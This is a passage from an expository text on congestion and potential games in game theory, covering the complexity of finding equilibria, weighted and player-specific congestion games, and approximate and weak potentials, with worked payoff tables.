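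In their example, three people travel from S to T through a network with two junctions, X and Y. The delays for one, two and three users are:

| Road | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The minimum-cost flow sends two travellers through X and one through Y. It uses the lanes with costs 2 and 3 from S to X and again from X to T, and one lane on each edge of the route through Y, with costs 4 and 1, for a total of 15. In the resulting equilibrium, each traveller through X has a cost of 6 and the traveller through Y has a cost of 5.

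If the travellers have different starting points or destinations, the problem is harder. Fabrikant and colleagues measure the difficulty using a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem in PLS asks for a solution that no small change can improve. There must be fast ways to produce a first solution, to calculate the cost of any solution, and to find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that none exists. Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is a problem of this kind, in which the solutions are profiles, the cost is $\Phi$, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy.

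Such a search always ends, but it may pass through a huge number of solutions first. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in PLS. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for general congestion games, for those in which all players have the same available strategies, and for network congestion games in which players can have different start and end points.

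The proof for the general case starts from another PLS-complete problem. Each person in a group must join one of two teams. Certain trios of people have weights, and a trio's weight counts as a penalty if all three end up on the same team. The task is to divide the group so that no single person can lower the total penalty by changing teams.

This becomes a congestion game with two resources for each trio, one for each team. A person who joins a team uses that team's resource for every trio they belong to. A resource costs nothing when one or two people use it, and costs each user the trio's weight when all three do. A person's cost is the total weight of their trios whose members are all on the same team, and $\Phi$ is the total penalty. The equilibria are exactly the divisions that the original problem asks for.

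### Long improvement paths

Fabrikant and colleagues also proved that some games of these three kinds have profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium has exponentially many steps, regardless of the order in which players move.

This can happen only if some costs are very large or very finely graded. If costs are whole numbers between 0 and $K$, then $\Phi$ is at most $nmK$ for $n$ players and $m$ resources. Each improvement lowers it by at least 1, so there are at most $nmK$ steps. A fifty-digit cost is short to write down but allows an enormous number of small improvements.

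Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, found that the strategy lists that prevent long paths, whatever the costs are, are those with the structure of a matroid. If $X$ and $Y$ are two strategies on such a list, the player can replace any resource that is only in $X$ with some resource that is only in $Y$ and still have a strategy on the list. Examples are a list of all sets of three resources out of ten and a list of all the ways to connect a set of towns without creating a loop. Lists of routes through a network generally do not have this property.

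If every player's list has this structure and $r$ is the largest number of resources in a strategy, the players reach an equilibrium after at most $n^2 m r$ best replies. To prove this, Ackermann and colleagues sort all the possible costs $c_k(x)$ from lowest to highest, replace each with its position in that order, and calculate $\Phi$ from the positions. There are at most $nm$ positions. A best reply on a matroid list breaks down into one-for-one swaps, none of which raises the cost and at least one of which lowers it. A swap that lowers the cost also lowers the position, so each best reply reduces $\Phi$ by at least 1. Since $\Phi$ is a sum of at most $nr$ terms, each at most $nm$, it can fall at most $n^2 m r$ times.

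Twenty drivers who choose between two roads therefore need at most 800 best replies, even if the delays are numbers with fifty digits.

The argument fails when a player can exchange one resource for two. A driver may prefer one road with a delay of 3 to two roads with delays of 2 each, but not if the delay of 3 rises to 5, although the order of the delays is unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues proved that such exchanges can make a sequence of best replies exponentially long. They can build a game with such a sequence from copies of any strategy list that is still not a matroid after one removes every strategy that contains another. Groups of players act as the digits of a binary counter. The sequence can be just as long if players move only when they can at least halve their cost.

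An equilibrium can be easy to compute even when best-reply paths are long. When all travellers go between the same two points, the method with parallel lanes finds an equilibrium quickly, but Ackermann and colleagues showed that in some of these networks, every sequence of best replies from certain starting profiles is exponentially long.

Finding a good equilibrium can be hard even when finding some equilibrium is easy. Ackermann and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, even when each player's strategies are the ways to connect a set of points without a loop. In that case, players who keep switching to best replies quickly reach some equilibrium. A fast algorithm for finding the lowest-cost one could also quickly decide whether a network has a closed route that visits every point exactly once, and so quickly solve every problem in NP, the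 class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

The PLS results rule out a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium only under a different assumption, that some problem in PLS has no fast algorithm. Nobody has proved that assumption. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, still an open question in late 2026, because every PLS problem would have a fast algorithm if the two were equal. The existence of exponentially long improvement paths does not depend on any such assumption.

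## Congestion games whose players differ: losing the potential, then the equilibrium

Rosenthal's proof assumes that costs add up over resources, that all users of a resource face the same cost, and that each user counts as one unit of load. His model also gives each player only one traveller to route. If we drop any of these assumptions, his formula for the potential can fail. Some of the resulting games have a different potential function, some have a pure equilibrium but no potential, and some have neither.

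### Costs set by the worst resource

Suppose that a player's cost is the highest cost among the resources they use, as when the slowest link in a network limits the speed of a download, and that a resource's cost never falls as its load rises. For each profile, we list the players' costs from highest to lowest. If a player cuts their own cost from 10 to 7 by switching, the only resources that become busier are ones they have just joined, and each of these now costs at most 7. The switch may therefore raise other players' costs, but not above 7, so the new list is lower than the old one at the first place where they differ. If we rank profiles by their lists, as a dictionary ranks words, every improvement lowers the rank, so the negative of the rank is a generalised ordinal potential.

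This argument also works when players add different amounts to the load. If each player uses only one resource, a player's highest cost is also their total cost, so the argument covers weighted players who choose among parallel roads. *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) uses the ranking for that case.

A pure equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if players care partly about the sum of their resources' costs and partly about the highest of those costs. Takazawa (2024), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*, notes that such games can lack a pure equilibrium even when each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, the structure that keeps best-reply paths short in ordinary congestion games.

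### Users who face different costs

Some differences between users do not rule out a potential. Suppose driver $i$ values a minute at $v_i$ dollars and road $k$ has a toll. Dividing the driver's costs by $v_i$ leaves the delay in minutes, which is the same for everyone, plus the toll divided by $v_i$, which depends only on the driver's own route. The game therefore has a weighted potential.

A more serious difference arises if congestion on one resource bothers some users more than others. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studies games in which each player chooses one resource from a common list. The payoff depends on the player, the resource and its number of users, and never rises as more players choose that resource. The model applies, for instance, to animals choosing where to feed. They may prefer different foods or fear predators to different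 degrees, but each additional animal at a feeding place leaves less for the others.

If there are only two resources, every improvement path ends. Suppose the players could cycle, and consider a moment in the cycle when a player has just moved to resource 2 and brought it to its largest number of users. Resource 1 then has its smallest number of users. Since the player preferred resource 2 even when it was most crowded and resource 1 was emptiest, that player will never want to return, so the cycle cannot close.

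With three resources and three players, even best replies can cycle. In Milchtaich's example, each player gets −10 from the resource with their own number and so avoids it. On the other two, the payoffs with $m$ users are:

| Player | $1/m - 2/3$ | $2(1/m - 2/3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | resource 2 | resource 3 |
| 2 | resource 3 | resource 1 |
| 3 | resource 1 | resource 2 |

A player who is alone gets 1/3 from the resource in the middle column and 2/3 from the one in the last column. With one other user, the payoffs are −1/6 and −1/3. A player therefore does better with the last column when alone on either resource, and with the middle column when sharing either with one other user.

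Write (2, 1, 1) for the profile in which player 1 uses resource 2 and the others use resource 1. The players can then move as follows:

| Profile | Next move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | player 1 to resource 3 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| (3, 1, 1) | player 2 to resource 3 | −1/3 to −1/6 |
| (3, 3, 1) | player 3 to resource 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| (3, 3, 2) | player 1 to resource 2 | −1/3 to −1/6 |
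| (2, 3, 2) | player 2 to resource 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| (2, 1, 2) | player 3 to resource 1 | −1/3 to −1/6 |

The last move leads back to (2, 1, 1), so the game has no potential of any kind.

The game still has two pure equilibria. At (3, 1, 2), each player is alone on their favourite resource and gets 2/3. At (2, 3, 1), each player is alone and gets 1/3, but would get −1/3 by moving to their favourite resource, which they would have to share. Play can also leave the cycle and stop at (3, 1, 2) if player 3 moves at (3, 1, 1) instead of player 2.

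### Adding the players one at a time

Milchtaich proved that every game of this kind has a pure equilibrium. Since there may be no function to maximise, the proof builds an equilibrium by adding one player at a time.

- Suppose that the players so far are at an equilibrium. A new player arrives and chooses a best reply, so one resource now has one more user than before.
- Players on the other resources still have no reason to move. Their own resources are no more crowded than before, and no other resource is less crowded. Only a player on the resource with the extra user may want to leave.
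- If one does, that player moves to a best reply. The resource they left returns to its earlier number of users, and the resource they joined now has the extra one.
- The process continues, with the extra user always on the resource that someone has just joined.

When a player moves, the resource they join has an extra user and no other resource does. From then on, their resource is never more crowded than it was at that moment, and the others are never less crowded. Their choice therefore remains a best reply, and nobody moves twice. With $n$ players present, the process reaches an equilibrium after at most $n$ moves. Building the equilibrium one player at a time takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves in total.

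For example, suppose player 1 gets 5 from resource A when alone, 1 from A when sharing it, and 4 from resource B when alone. Player 2 gets 5 from A whether or not player 1 shares it, and 2 from B. Player 1 arrives first and chooses A. Player 2 then also chooses A, so player 1 moves to B, and neither wants to move again.

This process finds an equilibrium of the full game by starting with fewer players. Milchtaich also proved that when all the players are present from the start, every profile has a path of best replies to an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic.

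Rosenthal's theorem allows the cost of a resource to fall as more players use it, but Milchtaich's does not. Matching pennies shows why. The two resources are heads and tails. The row player gets 1 for sharing a resource and −1 for being alone, and the column player gets the reverse. Each player's payoff depends only on the resource and its number of users, but the row player's payoff rises with that number, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

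The proof also depends on each player using a single resource. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking extended the theorem to games in which each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. With arbitrary lists of strategies, a pure equilibrium need not exist. In the earlier construction for the prisoner's dilemma, both players use a profile's resource together only at that profile. If the payoff from a resource can differ between players, each player's whole payoff at a profile can be assigned to that profile's resource. Milchtaich used this idea to represent every finite game as a network game with player-specific costs, none of which falls as the number of users grows.

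### Different payoffs and different weights

If players also add different amounts to the load, a game may have no pure equilibrium even when each player uses one resource. In an example from the 1996 paper, players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3, and the load on a resource is the total weight of its users. Players 1 and 2 choose between resources 2 and 3, and player 3 chooses between resources 1 and 3. At load $n$ the payoffs are:

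| Player | On resource 3 | On the other resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $1/(15n) + 1/4$ on resource 2 |
| 2 | $1/n$ | $1/n - 3/20$ on resource 2 |
| 3 | $1/n$ | $2/(3n)$ on resource 1 |

Each player's choice depends on only one of the other two players. The next table compares the payoffs. In each cell, the first number applies if the remaining player is not using resource 3, and the second applies if that player is using it.

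| Player | Position of the player who matters | Payoff on resource 3 | Payoff on the other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 3 is on resource 3 | 0.25, 0.17 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| 1 | player 3 is elsewhere | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| 2 | player 1 is on resource 3 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| 2 | player 1 is elsewhere | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| 3 | player 2 is on resource 3 | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.22, 0.22 |
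| 3 | player 2 is elsewhere | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.22 |

Player 1 wants to be on resource 3 exactly when player 3 is not, player 2 exactly when player 1 is not, and player 3 exactly when player 2 is not. Suppose player 1 is on resource 3 at an equilibrium. Then player 2 is not, so player 3 is, so player 1 is not, a contradiction. The same argument rules out an equilibrium with player 1 elsewhere. Three players in a circle cannot each do the opposite of the next one, although four could.

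Milchtaich's table summarises the results for games in which each player chooses one resource. All of these results assume that payoffs never rise with the load.

| | Equal weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same payoff functions for everyone | All improvement paths end | All improvement paths end |
| Two resources | All improvement paths end | All improvement paths end |
| Two players | All best-reply paths end | All best-reply paths end |
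| General case | Weakly acyclic | No guarantee |

Every entry except the last implies that a pure equilibrium exists. In the last row, letting payoffs differ between players removes the guarantee of a potential, and letting weights differ as well removes the guarantee of a pure equilibrium.

### Different weights and common costs

Now suppose that all users of a resource again face the same cost, but players still have different weights and strategies can contain several resources. In the earlier car and truck example, the sum of the times on arrival depended on which vehicle came first. But if we multiply each vehicle's time by its weight, 1 for the car and 2 for the truck, the sum is 7 in either order, $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3$ if the car arrives first and $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3$ if the truck does.

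This works for every cost of the form $a_k L + b_k$, where $L$ is the load. Let $w_j$ be the weight of player $j$ and $L_k$ the load on resource $k$, and define

$$\Phi = \sum_k \left[\frac{a_k}{2}\Bigl(L_k^2 + \sum_{j \text{ on } k} w_j^2\Bigr) + b_k L_k\right].$$

When a player of weight $w$ joins a resource with load $L$, its term in $\Phi$ rises by

$$\frac{a}{2}\bigl[(L + w)^2 - L^2 + w^2\bigr] + bw = w\,\bigl[a(L + w) + b\bigr],$$

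which is the player's weight times the cost they now face there. Leaving a resource reverses this. A switch therefore changes $\Phi$ by the player's weight times the change in their cost, so $\Phi$ is a weighted potential and every such game has a pure equilibrium. If we define a player's cost as their weight times the cost of their resources, as a firm with a fleet of $w$ trucks might, $\Phi$ is an exact potential.

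For other costs, we can try multiplying player $i$'s payments by some other positive number $\lambda_i$. If players $i$ and $j$ join a resource that already has load $r$, the order of their arrival does not matter when

$$\lambda_i\bigl[c(w_i + w_j + r) - c(w_i + r)\bigr] = \lambda_j\bigl[c(w_i + w_j + r) - c(w_j + r)\bigr].$$

The same multipliers must work for every resource and every $r$. They do if all costs have the form $a_k e^{\phi L} + b_k$ with the same positive $\phi$, because we can set $\lambda_i = 1 - e^{-\phi w_i}$. (If $\phi$ is negative, we reverse the sign of $\lambda_i$.) If the road takes $2^L$ minutes, the multipliers are 1/2 for the car and 3/4 for the truck, and the sum is 7 in either order.

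*Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2011) proved that these are the only continuous costs that guarantee a weighted potential in every weighted congestion game. When each player's cost is multiplied by the player's weight, only costs of the form $aL + b$ guarantee an exact potential. The proof applies Monderer and Shapley's four-step test to games with all possible weights.

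### Which costs guarantee an equilibrium

Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, determined which sets of continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game that uses them, whatever the players' weights and lists of strategies. For games with three or more players, these are the sets that contain only functions $aL + b$, or only functions $ae^{\phi L} + b$ with one common $\phi$. The same sets guarantee a potential, even though a game can have a pure equilibrium without one.

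The condition for two players is weaker. Each cost must be either nondecreasing or nonincreasing in the load, and any two nonconstant costs must be related by $c_1(L) = a\,c_2(L) + b$. The equation for the multipliers suggests why. With two players, $r$ is always zero, so a single ratio $\lambda_i/\lambda_j$ has to work.

If the two players' resources have costs of different shapes, the ratios can conflict. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020), in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, construct a family of games whose smallest members have two players and four resources. Suppose that resources A and B cost $9L$ and resources C and D cost $2L^2$. A player of weight 2 chooses {A, C} or {B, D}, and a player of weight 1 chooses {A, D} or {B, C}. The table gives the heavier player's cost first:

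| | {A, D} | {B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| **{A, C}** | 35, 29 | 36, 27 |
| **{B, D}** | 36, 27 | 35, 29 |

At the top left, the players share A, which costs each of them $9 \cdot 3 = 27$. The heavier player also has a cost of $2 \cdot 2^2 = 8$ for C, and the lighter one has a cost of 2 for D. The lighter player can cut their cost from 29 to 27 by switching, after which the players share C. The heavier player then cuts their cost from 36 to 35 by switching, and they share B. The heavier player prefers to share a resource with a linear cost and the lighter player prefers to share one with a quadratic cost, so they keep switching in a cycle, as in matching pennies.

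With three players, one cost function is enough. Harks and Klimm give an example in which all six resources cost $L^3$. Player 1 has weight 1 and chooses {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Player 2 has weight 2 and chooses {1, 2, 4} or {3, 5, 6}. Player 3 has weight 1 and always uses {3, 4}. The costs per unit of weight for players 1 and 2 are:

| | {1, 2, 4} | {3, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| **{1, 2, 3}** | 62, 81 | 66, 80 |
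| **{4, 5, 6}** | 66, 80 | 62, 81 |

Player 2 gains by leaving the cells with 81, and player 1 gains by leaving the cells with 66, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

Player 3 never moves but is needed, because without this player the condition for two players would apply. The overlapping routes make players 1 and 2 behave as if they were choosing between two identical resources with cost $2L^3 - (L + 1)^3$, which is −6, −11 and −10 at loads of 1, 2 and 3. So the player of weight 1 would rather share, and the player of weight 2 would rather be alone. Harks and Klimm show that any continuous cost other than the two permitted types can produce a combination that falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, and that this always leads to a game with such a cycle.

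Their result matters for road traffic because a still-common formula from the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads makes travel time depend on the fourth power of the load. For any cost function of this kind, some network with three players who have different routes has no pure equilibrium. Harks, Klimm and Matuschke (2020), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games*, later answered the same question for games in which a resource's cost can also depend on the loads of neighbouring resources.

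The same theorem applies to firms that split set-up costs in proportion to their size. If firm $i$ has weight $w_i$ and shares a process with set-up cost $F$, it pays $w_i F/L$. The costs per unit of weight, $F/L$, of different processes are multiples of one another, and Anshelevich and colleagues proved that every game between two such firms has a pure equilibrium. Chen and Roughgarden found counterexamples to the potential argument for games with weighted players in general.

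### Which strategies guarantee an equilibrium

Harks and Klimm allow any lists of strategies and restrict the costs. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking instead restrict the lists and allow any costs that never fall with the load. They proved that a weighted congestion game with such costs always has a pure equilibrium if each player's list is a matroid. Takazawa extends this result by letting the cost of a resource depend on exactly which players use it, and by letting a player's cost be something other than the sum of their resources' costs, such as the highest of them.

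These games need not have a potential. In an example from Milchtaich's 2015 paper, two players with weights 1 and 2 travel over two sections in succession. Each section has two parallel roads, which cost $\sqrt{L}$ in the first section and $0.35L$ in the second. Call the roads A and B in the first section and C and D in the second. Suppose that player 1 starts on A and C and player 2 on A and D, and that each switches both roads at once:

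| Who moves | From | To | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | A, C | B, D | 2.08 to 2.05 |
| Player 2 | A, D | B, C | 2.46 to 2.43 |
| Player 1 | B, D | A, C | 2.08 to 2.05 |
| Player 2 | B, C | A, D | 2.46 to 2.43 |

This is a cycle, so the game has no potential. But it has four pure equilibria, and in each one the players use different roads in both sections.

Milchtaich also asked which road networks guarantee a pure equilibrium for weighted players with a common start and destination whenever costs never fall with the load. Networks of parallel roads do, as do a few variations on three parallel roads, in which one road starts or ends partway along another, and networks made by joining any of these end to end. Every other network has weighted games without a pure equilibrium.

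### One player with several vehicles

A player may also control several vehicles and send them along different routes. In his work on indivisible travellers, Rosenthal showed that such a game may have no pure equilibrium, even though each vehicle counts as one unit and all vehicles on a road take the same time.

Suppose two roads each take 5 minutes to travel when one vehicle uses them, 10 when two do and 11 when three do. A dispatcher controls a bus, which must travel along both roads, and a van, which needs only one of them. An independent driver also needs one of the roads. The dispatcher wants to minimise the total travel time of the bus and the van.

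If the van and the driver choose different roads, each road has two vehicles. The bus takes 20 minutes and the van 10, a total of 30, and the driver takes 10. If they choose the same road, that road has three vehicles and the other has only the bus. The bus takes 16 minutes and the van 11, a total of 27, and the driver takes 11. There is no pure equilibrium, because the dispatcher gains by moving the van whenever the roads differ, and the driver gains by switching whenever they are the same.

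If the bus and the van had separate drivers, Rosenthal's theorem would apply, and the van and the independent driver would choose different roads. The dispatcher prefers that they share a road because this saves the bus four minutes and delays the van by only one. Rosenthal's $\Phi$ reflects the van's own time but not its effect on the bus.

### Every finite game as a weighted congestion game

Weighted network games can also represent every finite game, even if costs never fall as the load grows. Milchtaich chooses weights that identify the players. If two players have weights 1 and 2, a load of 1 on an edge means the first is alone, a load of 2 means the second is alone, and a load of 3 means both are there. A single cost function can then give the two players different costs when each is alone.

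This is matching pennies in that form. The row player has weight 1 and the column player weight 2. The four resources correspond to the four profiles, and each player uses the two that match their own choice. For example, the row player uses HH and HT when playing heads.

| Resource | Row player alone (load 1) | Column player alone (load 2) | Both (load 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | −3 | −3 | 0 |
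| HT | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| TH | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| TT | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The row player also has a fixed cost of 4, and the column player a fixed cost of 2, from resources the other player does not use. If both play heads, they share HH at no cost. The row player is alone on HT and has total cost $-5 + 4 = -1$, which is a win. The column player is alone on TH and has total cost $-1 + 2 = 1$, which is a loss. The other three profiles work the same way.

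A weighted congestion game therefore may or may not have a pure equilibrium. Any theorem that guarantees one must restrict the costs, the strategies or the weights.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

The PLS results concern how hard it is to find an equilibrium that is known to exist. When the players differ, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete for several kinds of game.

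Ackermann and Skopalik (2008), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games*, proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for networks with player-specific delays, even with only two players. For one-way roads, they start from the problem of finding routes for two travellers that have no road in common, which is known to be NP-complete. They replace each road with a small network of seven roads. If only one traveller passes through it, that traveller takes the shortest way. If both do, the delays always give one of them a reason to switch paths, as in matching pennies. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the travellers can avoid sharing a road in the original network. If the size of the network is fixed, a fast algorithm can decide whether a pure equilibrium exists.

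Dunkel and Schulz (2008), in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*, proved that deciding whether a network congestion game with weighted players has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it remains hard even when the numbers in the game are small. This is true whether or not players may split their traffic between routes, and if they may not, it is true even for a fixed number of players.

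### Approximate equilibria

In the two-player game with costs $9L$ and $2L^2$, the heavier player moves to cut their cost from 36 to 35. A player who ignores such small savings would not move. An $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium is a profile from which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of $\alpha$ by deviating alone. With $\alpha = 1$, this is an ordinary pure equilibrium.

Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019), in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*, find approximate equilibria with a function much like the one for linear costs. If resource $k$ costs $a_k L^2$, its term is

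$$\frac{a_k}{3}\Bigl(L_k^3 + 2\sum_{j \text{ on } k} w_j^3\Bigr).$$

Suppose that a player of weight $w$ joins a resource where the others' load is $xw$. The term rises by $a_k w^3(1 + x + x^2)$, while the player's weight times their cost there is $a_k w^3(1 + x)^2$. The second amount is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{(1 + x)^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 1 + \frac{x}{1 + x + x^2},$$

which is at least 1 and at most 4/3, its value when $x = 1$. The function therefore does not follow the player's cost exactly, but the error is limited. If a switch reduces a player's cost to less than three quarters of what it was, the function must fall. A sequence of such switches cannot go on for ever, and it ends at a profile from which nobody can cut their cost by more than a factor of 4/3.

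The factor is close to 1 when each player is small. If the other users of a road always have at least ten times a player's weight, the factor is at most about 1.09. This fits the earlier contrast between whole travellers and continuous traffic.

Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik, in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, had already shown that $4/3$-approximate equilibria exist for quadratic costs and $3/2$-approximate equilibria for concave costs. Christodoulou and colleagues found games with quadratic costs that have no $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium for any $\alpha$ below about 1.054. The smallest $\alpha$ that guarantees an approximate equilibrium for quadratic costs therefore lies between about 1.054 and $4/3$.

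The gap widens for higher degrees. If the costs are polynomials of degree at most $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, earlier researchers proved that an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium exists for $\alpha = d!$ and then for $\alpha = d + 1$. Caragiannis and Fanelli lowered this to $d$. For degree 4, as in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, Caragiannis and Fanelli's calculation gives about 2.33, while Christodoulou and colleagues have examples with no $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium for any $\alpha$ below 1.153. For large $d$, their examples rule out every $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{d}/(2 \ln d)$. The number of players in these examples must grow with $d$, because a game with $n$ players always has an $n$-approximate equilibrium if its costs never fall with the load.

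That bound of $n$ is nearly the best possible. Christodoulou and colleagues construct $n$-player games, with costs that jump once from one level to another, in which no $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium exists for $\alpha$ below a multiple of $n/\ln n$. They also prove that deciding whether a polynomial game has an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium is NP-complete for every rational $\alpha$ in the range where their examples have none. Allowing approximate equilibria therefore makes the existence question easy only if the factor is large enough.

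## Pure equilibria in games without a potential

Milchtaich's player-specific congestion games always have a pure equilibrium, even when their best replies cycle and they have no potential of any kind. A potential is therefore not necessary for a pure equilibrium, though it is sufficient. Several weaker conditions also guarantee a pure equilibrium. Most still use a function on strategy profiles, but the function has to reflect fewer of the players' deviations.

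### Functions that reflect only best replies

An equilibrium depends only on the players' best replies, so a function can locate one without ranking a player's other strategies correctly. Voorneveld (2000), in *Best-response potential games*, studied functions $P$ for which

$$\arg\max_{s_i} P(s_i, s_{-i}) = \arg\max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every combination of the others' strategies. Here $\arg\max$ means the set of strategies at which a function is highest, so the right-hand side is the set of player $i$'s best replies. Such a function is a best-reply potential.

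Suppose that the column player in matching pennies can also pass and receive 2 whatever the row player does:

| | H | T | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1; $P = 1$ | −1, 1; $P = 0$ | 1, 2; $P = 3$ |
| **T** | −1, 1; $P = 0$ | 1, −1; $P = 1$ | 0, 2; $P = 2$ |

The four profiles on the left still form an improvement cycle, so the game lacks even a generalised ordinal potential. But passing is always the column player's best reply, and $P$ is a best-reply potential. Its maximum is at (H, Pass), the game's only pure equilibrium.

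Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk weakened the condition again in 2006 in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*. If $P$ is a pseudo-potential, any strategy that maximises $P$ against the others' strategies must be a best reply, but a best reply need not maximise $P$. At a maximum of $P$, each player's strategy maximises $P$ against the others' strategies, so it is a best reply and the profile is an equilibrium.

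The difference matters when players are indifferent. The payoffs in this game come from Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 1; $P = 0$ | 1, 0; $P = 3$ | 0, 1; $P = 4$ |
| **B** | 1, 0; $P = 1$ | 0, 1; $P = 2$ | 0, 0; $P = 0$ |

From (T, L), the row player gains by moving to B, then the column player by moving to C, then the row player by returning to T, and then the column player by returning to L. All four moves are best replies, and a best-reply potential would have to rise at each step of this cycle, so the game has none. But $P$ is a pseudo-potential. At (T, C) the column player has two best replies, L and R, and $P$ is higher at R, which leads to the equilibrium (T, R).

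### When players react to a total

In a game of strategic complements, a player's best reply rises when the others choose higher strategies, as when firms match each other's prices. In a game of strategic substitutes it falls, as when a firm produces less because its rivals produce more. Dubey and colleagues proved that both kinds of game have pseudo-potentials if the others affect each player only through an aggregate, such as the sum of their strategies. The result holds even if the strategies don't form a continuous range, so it covers Cournot firms that can build only whole plants.

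The pseudo-potential is easy to construct for substitutes when each player chooses a whole number $x_i$ and reacts to $\sigma_i$, the sum of the others' numbers. For each $k$, let $\theta_i(k)$ be a threshold such that player $i$ wants to choose $k$ or more exactly when $\sigma_i$ is below it. The thresholds never rise with $k$. Now let

$$P = \sum_i \bigl[\theta_i(1) + \dots + \theta_i(x_i)\bigr] - \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j.$$

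The part of $P$ that depends on $x_i$ is the sum of $\theta_i(k) - \sigma_i$ over all $k$ up to $x_i$. Player $i$'s best reply maximizes this sum because it includes every positive term and no negative ones. For complements, the best reply rises with $\sigma_i$, and the same construction works with the signs reversed.

For example, suppose that three firms can each open up to two plants. A firm wants two plants if its rivals have none, one plant if they have one or two, and no plants if they have more. The thresholds are 2.5 for the first plant and 0.5 for the second. $P$ reaches its maximum, $3 \times 2.5 - 3 = 4.5$, when each firm opens one plant, and this is an equilibrium. The construction uses only best replies, so the firms may have different costs and face any demand curve that produces replies of this kind.

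The same idea works when players react only to their neighbours in a network. Bervoets and Faure study people who provide a good that also benefits their neighbours. Each person wants the total from themselves and their neighbours to reach 1, so the best reply is $1 - \sigma_i$, or zero if the neighbours already provide 1 or more. The function

$$P = \sum_i \Bigl(x_i - \tfrac12 x_i^2\Bigr) - \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} x_i x_j$$

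is a best-reply potential. If three people stand in a line, there are two pure equilibria. In one, the two people at the ends provide 1 each and $P = 1$. In the other, only the person in the middle provides the good and $P = 1/2$.

Both functions require players to influence each other, because the product $x_i x_j$ enters both players' calculations. When influence runs only one way, a game of strategic substitutes may have no pure equilibrium. In Milchtaich's weighted congestion game with three players in a circle, for example, each player wants to do the opposite of one other player, who does not react to them.

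Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, also proved that, under broad conditions, players who take turns making best replies cannot cycle in aggregative games with monotone best replies.

### Weak acyclicity

A finite game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other paths cycle. A weak potential is a function $P$ such that, at every profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one profitable deviation raises $P$. Other profitable deviations may lower it. Milchtaich states in the 2026 paper that a finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential, and credits the result to Monderer and Shapley and to Kukushkin. An earlier version of the paper, *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* (2013), also contains the equivalence.

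In a finite game with a weak potential, players who make only the profitable deviations that raise it must stop at an equilibrium, as with an ordinary potential. Conversely, for a weakly acyclic game, let

$$P(s) = -(\text{the number of steps in the shortest improvement path from } s \text{ to an equilibrium}).$$

At any profile that is not an equilibrium, the first step of a shortest path raises $P$ by 1. For games without improvement cycles, Milchtaich uses a function of the same form that counts the steps in the longest path instead.

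Every pseudo-potential of a finite game is a weak potential. At a profile that is not an equilibrium, some player's strategy is not a best reply, so it does not maximise $P$ against the others' strategies. Switching to a strategy that does raises both $P$ and the player's payoff.

One of Milchtaich's examples, a game with three players and two strategies each, can be described as a party. Ann wants to come unless Ben would be the only other guest. Ben feels the same about Cal, and Cal about Ann. Each gets 1 for making the choice they prefer, given what the others do, and 0 otherwise. If only Ann is there, Ben arrives and Ann leaves. Then Cal arrives and Ben leaves, and finally Ann returns and Cal leaves. Ann is alone again, so the game has no potential.

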